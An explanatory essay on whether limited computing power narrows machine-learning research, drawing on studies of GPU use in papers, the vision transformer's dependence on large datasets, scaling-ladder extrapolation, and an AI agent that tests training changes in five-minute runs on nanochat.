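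Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) made the newest count of researchers' hardware, in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for the number and model of GPUs (the chips on which most AI researchers run experiments). They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the chip's theoretical top speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the speed of four A100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more GPUs. Papers with company authors reported more powerful hardware.

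This measure leaves out how long the chips ran, and only 38.5% of the papers reported both the model and the number of chips. The most powerful hardware appeared in papers on AI agents, code and language modelling, and the least powerful in papers on traditional subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis. Researchers may choose syntax because they have few chips, or research on syntax may need few chips.

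An earlier study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found less difference between universities and companies. It examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, with no clear difference between academic and company papers, although companies dominated where total processing power was highest. Papers also tend to understate the hardware used. In 140 cases where Hao and colleagues could compare survey answers with the papers, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% said fewer.

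### What four GPUs can test

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions how many GPUs they could use for one experiment, and for how long (*$100K or 100 Days*). The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more. Allen and Taufer still used these figures in November 2026 (*Who Gets to Do Computing Research*).

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long well-known models would take to train on such hardware. Their results for Pythia, a family of language models, show what a team with four A100s could test. Each comparison takes two runs, one with the new method and one without. The last column assumes the team has the chips to itself for 123 days, the median project length in Hao and colleagues' survey.

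| Model size (parameters) | Days for one training run | Days for a comparison | Comparisons per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| 410 million | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 36 | 3 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 142 | 0 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 340 | 0 |

The team can run twenty small comparisons or three medium-sized ones, but it can't finish even one at 2.8 billion parameters. It would be right to avoid ideas that need a larger test, since it would never see the result. Whether the field loses anything depends on whether someone else tests them.

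Between 70% and 80% of the academics surveyed used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Only 17% did any pre-training, which means training a model from scratch on general data, and their models had under a billion parameters. Most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. But Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

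An earlier survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that a lack of talent limited researchers' choice of projects more than a lack of compute did. Its authors told AIhub that researchers also had to change their plans more often because of talent or data than because of compute. Some researchers may never plan a project that their chips couldn't handle, which would hide the effect of compute on changed plans. This is less likely to explain the finding on choice of projects, because the survey asked about that directly. CSET carried out the survey before the US began its pilot of a shared national AI resource, and compute needs have grown much larger since then. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that every modest experiment is due to a shortage of chips.

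Researchers also differ widely in how much compute they have, which averages don't show. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people, or 6.6%, had about 86% of all the GPUs respondents had.

### Fewer large models and more work on released ones

The clearest change at universities is that they build fewer large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most training compute for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

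*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) also argued that companies were gaining control of the field, and Thompson said, according to MIT Sloan, that academics were being priced out. The argument concerned the inputs and outputs of research, so it is better evidence of who could do the work than of which questions nobody asked. The same is true of *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012 as a natural experiment. Large technology companies and elite universities participated more in the conferences afterwards, and the paper attributed the growing gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to compute.

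Besiroglu and colleagues looked at topics directly, using about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in 25 subfields of machine learning. They counted words related to compute in the abstracts, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. The list also included words such as "size", "memory" and "days", so the counts reflect how researchers described their work more than how much compute they used. The academic share of a topic can also fall because companies publish more on it, even if no academics stop working on it.

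Many researchers have turned to models that companies have already trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total. In Hao and colleagues' later sample, 49% of papers were about running or applying finished models, 36% about adapting them and 13% about pre-training. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* reports that nearly 90% of the papers in its sample had academic authors and about half had company authors. Researchers who could have trained their own models therefore use released ones too.

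This shift doesn't have to narrow research, because released models let a researcher with four GPUs study systems that took thousands of GPUs to train. But a researcher who starts from a finished model can't easily find out whether a different design or training method would have produced a better model.

### Ideas that nobody tests

The whole field would have a streetlight bias only if companies as well as universities skipped expensive experiments, and some of the skipped ideas were good enough to justify the compute. Counting papers can't show this, because an idea that nobody tests doesn't produce a paper.

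Khandelwal and colleagues give one example of a delayed test. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Researchers at first attributed much of its success to its training objective, which rewarded the model for telling the right caption from wrong ones. Better-controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too early because academic groups could not afford such experiments. They put the delay at three years, though the two papers they cite are from 2021 and 2023.

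The example supports a modest version of the claim. Comparisons that need a lot of compute can come late, and other researchers may build on a wrong explanation in the meantime. But a team at Google did run this comparison.

### What researchers do with more compute

The best test would be to give some machine-learning researchers more compute than others, for reasons unrelated to their ideas, and see whether their topics changed. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Research on BERT grew after the model's release, which comes close to such a test, but there is no comparison group to show how much of the growth came from access and how much from the ordinary appeal of a successful model.

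The nearest substitute for direct evidence comes from research in other sciences. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects on XSEDE, a programme that allocated time on American supercomputers. A committee first decided how much time each project needed, ignoring the shortage. Each quarter, XSEDE then used a formula to cut these amounts to fit the supply. Projects with the same assessed need could therefore get different amounts of computing time.

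A 10% larger allocation led to 15% more papers. It also moved researchers towards newer and less popular topics, including some they had not worked on before. The papers received fewer citations but appeared in equally good journals. Boudou and McKeon take this as a sign that the topics were unfashionable rather than that the work was poor.

This study is good evidence that a shortage of compute narrows research, but it doesn't show that researchers had avoided ideas that take a lot of compute to test, because a new topic may need a much smaller simulation than an old one. The researchers had also requested computing time for particular projects before they knew how much they would get, so the study shows more about how they used the extra time than about what they would have proposed if compute had been plentiful from the start.

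The arrival of the first computers is better evidence that a shortage of computing power can delay work on good ideas. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced 2,200 computers installed at 184 American universities, most of them between 1950 and 1970. They compared the subjects that had relied most on hand or mechanical calculation in the early 1940s with other subjects at the same university. They then checked how the gap between them changed at universities that had a computer and at those that didn't have one yet.

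Ten years after a computer arrived, the calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences were producing about 15% more papers, with 22% more citations per paper, relative to other subjects. In the social sciences the gains were 10% and 32%. There was no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where early use of calculation did not predict later use of computers well. If computers had only made it easier to publish weak work, citations per paper should have fallen. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that scientists already had valuable ideas they couldn't carry out. In 1922, for example, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed forecasting the weather by calculation, but nobody made it work on a digital computer until about 1950.

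These gains measure what scientists lost because computing was scarce, not because they chose badly. A physicist in 1940 who avoided an impossible calculation was using her time well. To find streetlight bias, the economists would have needed cases in which scientists could and should have done a demanding calculation but chose easier ones.

Weaker evidence points in the same direction. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) found, in data on over five million publications, that papers combining AI with supercomputing were up to three times more likely to introduce something new. But scientists with the most original ideas may be the ones who seek out supercomputers, so the supercomputers may not be the cause.

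A better test in machine learning may soon be possible. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. According to Allen and Taufer, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre that is now working out how the permanent version will operate. If the permanent version has too many applicants, it could ration compute by formula, as XSEDE did, and compare what researchers study afterwards.

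### The hardware lottery

The kind of hardware available also affects which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Such cases can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

Neural networks are the best-known example. Researchers had the main method for training them by the 1980s, but it required a vast number of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors did slowly. Engineers later built graphics chips for video games, which need similar arithmetic. In 2012, a neural network trained on two of these chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field then switched to neural networks.

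A hardware lottery can occur even if everyone chooses tests sensibly. Two ideas may need the same number of calculations, yet one may take ten times as long to test because the chips handle its calculations badly. A laboratory that compares how much it expects to learn per hour of computing will then prefer the faster idea, and on current chips it will be right. A hardware lottery distorts how long tests take, whereas streetlight bias is a mistake in choosing among tests given how long they take.

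Plentiful AI labour could reduce one part of this problem. Unusual ideas often run slowly because nobody has written efficient low-level code for them. When Khandelwal and colleagues timed Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, they used routines that its developers had written specially for it. Automated researchers could write such routines for many neglected designs. Changing the chips would be much harder, and Hooker warned that increasingly specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue unconventional ideas.

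### Scarcity and efficient methods

Some researchers think that a shortage of compute does more good than harm, because it forces people to find methods that need less of it. Khandelwal and colleagues tested how much faster a small laboratory could train models by combining existing techniques that speed up training or save memory. They left out any technique that might change what the model learned. The best combinations trained Pythia models 4.3 times as fast, on average, as the standard settings. A one-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 18 days instead of 41, so a 123-day project had time for three comparisons instead of one.

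Khandelwal and colleagues used techniques that other hardware and software developers had developed over many years. Their result shows that scarcity gives researchers a reason to use efficient methods, but it is weaker evidence on whether scarcity leads researchers to invent them.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a stronger example. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that American restrictions pushed Chinese engineers to innovate by forcing them to work with much less compute than their American counterparts. The argument depends partly on DeepSeek's own claims about its training costs, and nobody can observe what the same engineers would have invented with more chips. DeepSeek also still had far more compute than a university laboratory.

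Judging by citations, modest experiments also seem worthwhile. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that Chen and colleagues could measure, the 20% with the most GPU power accounted for 84–90% of the total power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic and other differences, papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

These figures are some comfort for researchers with few chips, but they don't show that having more chips would help them little. Researchers choose ideas that suit their hardware, so the figures compare small experiments on ideas that work at a small scale with large experiments on other ideas. And if the benefit of large experiments comes from a few exceptional discoveries, an average across thousands of papers could miss it.

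### Whether companies take up the costly ideas

Universities could safely leave expensive tests to companies if companies ran the right ones. AI research had such a division of labour for decades before a few companies began to dominate the whole field, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Companies have the means, since they carry out almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, according to *Who is leading in AI* (2023). They have tested some ideas that universities could not, including the explanation for CLIP's success and the vision transformer, an image-recognition design whose advantage appeared only in large tests.

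A company that trains a model ten times larger with the same method spends a lot, but it is mostly applying what it already knows rather than testing a new idea. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to value small improvements in well-explored areas, because these can make a product better, and academics to look for new insights. An idea is therefore most likely to go untested if it needs a lot of compute and would improve understanding but lead to no obvious product.

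Secrecy makes it hard to tell how many expensive ideas are neglected. Stanford HAI points out that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an all-academic team would release its code about 81% of the time, and an all-company team about 49%. Companies have even less reason to publish their failures, so a university researcher often can't know whether companies have already tried and dropped an expensive idea that seems neglected.

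Public funding fills only part of the gap. In the 2025 financial year, the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants on roughly the same total budget, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer worry that academics will choose topics that can get funded over those they think most important. This pressure could favour expensive research if the topics that get funded are large national projects, so academics' choice of topics doesn't depend only on how much compute they have.

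The division of labour would also be less useful to a leading AI company than it is to a university. A university group can leave a large test to someone with more chips and may eventually read about the result, but a leading company could only leave it to rivals of similar size.

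## The vision transformer and other ideas that needed large tests

Google's vision transformer was less accurate than convolutional networks when researchers trained it on about a million pictures, but more accurate when they trained it on 300 million. Convolutional networks, which were the best image-recognition systems until 2020, slide small filters across a picture. Their design relies on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, relies on much weaker assumptions. It takes a sequence of items, usually pieces of words, and learns which of them to relate to each other.

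In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unchanged transformer to pictures. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gave 196 squares. They turned each square into a list of numbers, added information about its place in the sequence, and treated the squares like the words of a sentence. At the start of training the network has no information about which squares are next to each other in the picture, so it has to learn from examples what a convolutional network has built in.

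The team trained its networks on three collections of labelled pictures: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and Google's JFT-300M. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and counted how many test pictures it labelled correctly. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), a Google team with some of the same members, had already done the same with a convolutional network in *Big Transfer (BiT)*.

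| Training pictures | Vision transformer, Large | Vision transformer, Huge | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.5% | – | 81.3% |
| 14 million | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| 303 million | 87.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

Fine-tuning at a higher resolution and averaging the network's weights raised the transformers' scores in the last row to 87.8% and 88.6%. On the same 303 million pictures, the Large transformer used about a fifteenth as much chip time as the convolutional network, and the Huge version used about a quarter as much.

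The three collections differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

### What a small test would have shown

A researcher who had only ImageNet would have seen the new design lose by almost five percentage points, and the Large version do worse than the smaller Base version, which scored 77.9%. She could reasonably have concluded that the design was poor and that enlarging it made it worse. Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that another team had already tried a very similar design but had not trained it on a large scale. That team's design used squares of 2 by 2 pixels, which limited it to small pictures.

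However, the small test lacked pictures more than compute. On JFT-300M, a small vision transformer scored 80.7% after 55 exaFLOPs of training (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), and a convolutional network scored 77.5% after 50. Training the Large version on ImageNet took roughly 140 exaFLOPs, judging by the number of pictures each run processed. So the misleading test used more compute than a test that would have given the right answer.

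Outsiders couldn't use JFT-300M, but ImageNet-21k was public, and Kolesnikov and colleagues had remarked that researchers mostly overlooked it. Training the Large version on it would have taken about 30 days on a rented machine with eight cores of Google's AI chips. That test would have shown the gap shrinking from 4.8 points to 0.2, a good reason to try training on more images. So an idea may look expensive to test only because researchers habitually use the wrong inexpensive test.

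The ImageNet test was also unfair to the new design. Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the Base version on ImageNet alone with settings better suited to a small dataset. Its score rose from 77.9% to 83.1%, after 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs and up to 20 hours of fine-tuning. Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, described the original ImageNet results as "an afterthought" and improved them with a few minor changes. The Large version, trained only on ImageNet, reached 84.0% in *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022). A newer variant reached 86.0% in *ViT-5* (2026), while the best convolutional network in that comparison reached 85.5%.

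These improvements took skill and patience but little compute, so a company with abundant AI labour could have found them, though it might not have looked. Touvron and colleagues already knew that the design worked on a large collection. Without that result, it is hard to see why anyone would have spent weeks improving a network that trailed by almost five points, unless labour was so plentiful that every idea that performed poorly got the same attention.

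Later work also reduced the apparent advantage of the vision transformer at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNet, a convolutional network from about the same time as the first vision transformers, on roughly 4 billion pictures. It scored 90.4%, about the same as vision transformers trained with comparable compute. Smith and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had also found that a well-designed convolutional network did at least as well as transformers of similar size after training on a large collection of pictures.

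The large test therefore kept researchers from unfairly rejecting a good design, but it didn't prove that the design was better than the best alternative. If Google had never run the test, image recognition might have lost little accuracy, but it might have lost other benefits, since a transformer can use similar components for pictures and text.

### Few-shot learning and reasoning

Few-shot learning means putting a few worked examples in a language model's prompt so it can do a new task without further training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the use of one model for many tasks without retraining back to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. A year later OpenAI tested the idea properly with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and typically received 10 to 100 examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that, across 42 benchmarks, scores rose faster as models grew when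 the prompt included examples than when it didn't.

Few-shot learning helps small models much less than large ones. *Small Language Models* (2024) found that giving small models five examples improved their results by only 2.1% on average and made some models worse. A researcher with only small models might have dismissed few-shot learning as a minor trick.

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, that took about 315,000 exaFLOPs, or 74 times as much as the Huge vision transformer. But few-shot learning was not the only reason to train GPT-3, and once the model was trained, testing few-shot learning by putting examples in its prompt took very little compute. Companies can make such discoveries as a by-product of training larger models, but they would have to find them some other way if their training runs stopped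 growing.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has a similar history. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI popularized the method with its o1 model in 2024, and DeepSeek published its version, R1, in January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning alone to raise its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

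DeepSeek then tried the method on a model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 training steps, it only matched an existing reasoning model of the same size. Another model of that size, trained on R1's answers instead, did much better on every benchmark. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company concluded that small models need "enormous computational power" for this kind of training and might still not match those trained on a stronger model's answers.

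A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. A model that solves 15.6% of its problems succeeds about once in six attempts, while a model that solves one in 10,000 provides almost no successes. A test on the weaker model could therefore show no benefit from a method that works well on stronger models.

Later experiments suggest that the model does not need to be so large. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successful uses of reinforcement learning on models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) used only four GPUs, but it started from a small model that had already learned from R1's answers, so it depended on DeepSeek's expensive experiment. Other teams succeeded with 7-billion-parameter models that had not learned from R1. A modest test could therefore have shown that the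 method worked, though perhaps not how well it would work in a much larger model.

DeepSeek's decisive test needed a very large starting model, but the company had already trained one, V3, for general use. As with GPT-3, testing the new idea added to an investment the company had made for other reasons.

### Major advances from modest experiments

The original transformer took far less compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper took 40 exaFLOPs, on one machine with eight chips. That is less compute than it took to train the smallest vision transformer on JFT-300M. Comparing 18 networks in the vision transformer paper took about 15,700 exaFLOPs, nearly 400 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

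Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into the experiments that introduced each one. The estimates vary widely.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, an algorithm for adjusting a network during training | 2017 | 18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 40 |
| FlashAttention, a faster routine for the transformer's main operation | 2022 | 622 |
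| Chinchilla, a rule for choosing model size and amount of text | 2022 | 105,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only some parts of a network for each token | 2024 | 119,000 |

About half of the 36 would have been possible for researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result, so a researcher could check them without fully training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. A short test of one method for dividing training among machines required hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

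These figures are strong evidence that important ideas can come from small tests, but weaker evidence that small tests are enough. Barnett counted only the published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed the ideas at larger scales. The catalogue also contains only successes, so ideas that nobody tested can't appear in it.

Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount needed rose 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach a million exaFLOPs by 2028. But hardware also improved each year, and researchers may have used the extra compute because they had it. Barnett expects that if compute became scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop poor ones sooner and probably shift towards innovations that need less compute to develop. The streetlight argument also predicts this shift, although Barnett describes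 it as a way of adapting to the shortage.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Counting innovations gives a small refinement the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how many times more compute the older method needed to match the result of each main advance in training language models. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and extrapolated the results to larger models.

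The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 77 times for the compute levels of 2017. For 2023 levels, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone.

The advances between 2012 and 2023 that could be accounted for multiply to a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule together gave about 1,309 times, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit hardly depended on scale. For someone training very small models, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20 times.

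The transformer is therefore both the most scale-dependent advance in the study and one of those that took the least compute to discover. Its benefit grew with scale, but it already beat existing methods in small tests. An idea is at risk of neglect only if it does worse than existing methods in small tests, as the vision transformer did on ImageNet. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may hurt performance at small scales and improve it at large ones, but none of the innovations they measured did this.

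Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are uncertain because the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters. The 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the experiments, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed the results of past models instead of training new ones, found almost no progress from methods that improve faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers directly, which is better evidence about the two designs but not about models thousands of times larger.

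Even if past advances did favour large scales, that may be because most good ideas are large-scale methods. Or, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, researchers may have found such methods because their compute kept growing. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips might find other good ideas that suit its size, and it would not be wrong to choose different experiments.

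The same paper gives an extreme model of how algorithms could depend on scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI system's capability depends on T, the compute used to train it, and A, the quality of its algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until T grows too. A company that will never train with T above 100 should ignore the second improvement, however much it would help a company with more compute. In this model, the company would lose only by neglecting ideas that become useful at scales between its usual test and its largest training run.

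### The scaling ladder

Laboratories can look for ideas in that range without testing each one at full size. To build a scaling ladder, they train the old and new methods at several small sizes, plot how the error falls as compute rises, and extend the trend. They then test the most promising methods at a larger size. For many methods, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by roughly the same percentage, not counting any error that no amount of training can remove.

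Suppose an old method's error falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. A new method's error starts higher but falls by 20% with each such increase.

| Compute units | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method's error | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.1 |
| New method's error | 30.0 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 12.3 |

The old method has the lower error in every test up to 100 units, so a laboratory that compared only the errors would choose it every time. But the gap shrinks from 10 to 6 to 3 across those tests, and a laboratory that extended the trend would predict that the new method takes the lead at about 2,800 units. Running both methods at the three smallest sizes takes 222 units, about 1% of the 20,000 needed to compare them directly at 10,000.

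Small measurement errors can make the prediction wrong. If the new method's error at 100 units were measured as 20.0 instead of 19.2, a line through its first and last results would put the crossing near 15,000 units. A laboratory planning a run of 10,000 units would then reject a method it should have used.

A ladder of tests at increasing sizes also has to increase the right thing. Training the vision transformer on more pictures closed its gap with convolutional networks, but using a larger network on the same 1.3 million pictures widened it. Kolesnikov and colleagues had already found that enlarging only the model or only the data could make a convolutional network's results worse, and that both had to grow together. Researchers may also need to adjust settings at each size, or the trend will reflect poor tuning instead of the method.

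OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan ran into these problems in 2020, when they used small experiments to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Their rule recommended too little text. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of their parameters and a training setting that should have changed with scale. The Chinchilla researchers corrected the rule in 2022. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the corrected rule works better at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 levels of compute, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

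Researchers can't extrapolate from a ladder when its small models show no measurable improvement, as when a model solves no problems with or without reinforcement learning. More sensitive measurements can sometimes help, such as recording how much probability a model assigns to the right answer even when it chooses a wrong one.

Ladders also take compute, which matters when automated researchers produce many ideas. Testing a hundred ideas at 1, 10 and 100 units would take 11,100 units. A laboratory could instead test all of them at 1 unit, the best ten at 10 and the best one at 100, for a total of 300. But the new method in the example would probably fail at the first step, before anyone could see its slope. Testing every idea at both 1 and 10 units would take 1,100 units and give a rough slope for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ideas start behind and later overtake,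 which nobody has measured.

### Small gains that fade

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. One of the interviewed AI researchers warned of this, and the gains that AI agents find in very short runs might be an example. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a hybrid that passed pictures through a convolutional network before the transformer. With 106 exaFLOPs it scored 84.9%, better than a plain vision transformer that had used 224. At around 1,600 exaFLOPs both designs scored 87.1%, so the convolutional network no longer helped. Gains can also shrink when researchers combine them. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose separate effects implied a 21.7-fold saving produced only a 7.9-fold saving together. Overrating an idea is easier to correct than wrongly rejecting it, because a laboratory usually tests a promising method again at a larger size before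 relying on it.

### Ideas that left no record

The examples here are all ideas that were eventually tested and worked, so they don't show how many similar ideas would have failed. Google's researchers had reason to expect success because transformers had kept improving with scale on text. They also had the images and a convolutional network to compare against. An idea without those advantages might be just as good but is more likely to be much worse. A laboratory that gave a large test to every idea that lost in small ones, because the vision transformer had succeeded that way, would waste most of its compute.

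Researchers may have neglected good ideas even if no examples can be found, because an idea that failed a small test in 2015 and never got a larger one leaves at most a discouraging result in somebody's files. As with checking a surrogate in drug research, estimating how many good ideas researchers lose this way requires running a random sample of the failures at a large scale. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and most of its compute would probably go to ideas that deserved to fail.

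Better hardware can let researchers retest an idea that was wrongly rejected, as graphics chips did for neural networks. A company with abundant AI labour but a fixed stock of chips would have to rely on more efficient algorithms to make old ideas practical to test, and on its automated researchers to retry ideas that had already failed.

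## Agents that test each idea in five minutes

The vision transformer is a good design, but it looked poor when Google's researchers trained it on ImageNet alone, a test that took about 140 exaFLOPs. AI agents now judge ideas by training runs hundreds of times smaller. The best-known such system is *autoresearch* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gives an AI agent a working program that trains a small language model on one chip, and leaves the agent to improve the program overnight.

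The agent can edit only one file, which contains the model's design, its settings and the training procedure. After each edit, the agent trains a new model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. This allows about 12 tests an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

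Very different edits can be compared because each test runs for the same length of time. A larger model may learn more from each word but get through fewer words in five minutes, and the score shows which effect is stronger. Karpathy points out that the agent will therefore find the best model that chip can train in that time.

The rule always rejects an idea whose benefit appears only after more than five minutes of training. Suppose a more gradual training schedule gives a slightly worse model after five minutes but a much better one after two hours. The agent will record a worse score and undo the edit. It will also undo a design that helps only models too large to train in five minutes on one chip. A scaling ladder might reveal these benefits by testing each idea at several scales, but the agent tests at only one.

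Other ideas are out of reach for reasons that have little to do with compute. The agent can't change the training text because it isn't allowed to edit the file that prepares that text. It also has no reason to make improvements that the score doesn't measure, such as more truthful answers. If two edits help only together, the agent has to make both at once to see the benefit.

### Seven hundred changes in two days

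In March 2026 a private version of the system worked for two days on nanochat, Karpathy's open-source program for training small language models. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists several of the helpful changes. The agent added a multiplier whose absence had left the model's attention too spread out, loosened an overly strict limit on how far back some layers could look, and improved the starting values and several training settings.

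The agent had tested all its changes on a 12-layer model, but nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that they also helped a 24-layer model. The leaderboard records how long eight chips take to train a model as capable as GPT-2. With the agent's changes, that time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The larger model needed about 8% less training text to match GPT-2, and the rest of the saving presumably came from faster training steps.

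Luck is an unlikely explanation. Seven identical runs of the previous record had capability scores from 0.251 to 0.268, so a single good run would have been weak evidence. But five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, well above the 0.257 needed.

This result counts against the view that small tests usually mislead. A 12-layer model takes about five minutes to train on eight chips, so the changes carried over to a run about 24 times as long. The small tests also used compute sensibly. If each took five minutes on the same eight chips, all 700 used as much chip time as about 29 full-length runs. Only about 3% of the agent's ideas helped, so testing 29 of them at full length would have found about one improvement instead of 20.

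Doubling the depth is still a weak test of whether the changes work at large scale. The step was larger than it sounds, because nanochat's depth setting also controls the model's width and the length of training. But the 24-layer model takes only about 40 exaFLOPs to train, according to nanochat's documentation, and GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much in 2020. The two nanochat models also have the same basic design and measure of success. Because the leaderboard entry covers all the changes together, a few could have been useless or even harmful in the larger model.

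The run shows that the ideas that passed the small tests were good on the whole. But nobody seems to have tried the roughly 680 rejected changes on a 24-layer model, so we don't know how many good ideas failed the small tests.

A month earlier, small tests of nanochat had led to a wrong setting for the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. The program used a value that suited 12 layers, but a 26-layer model worked better with twice as much. The 12-layer tests alone would not have revealed this. Doubling the batch size cut the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76, about 5%. This kind of error is easy to correct once someone has run the larger experiment. nanochat now calculates the batch size from the number of layers, so later users don't need to repeat the larger test.

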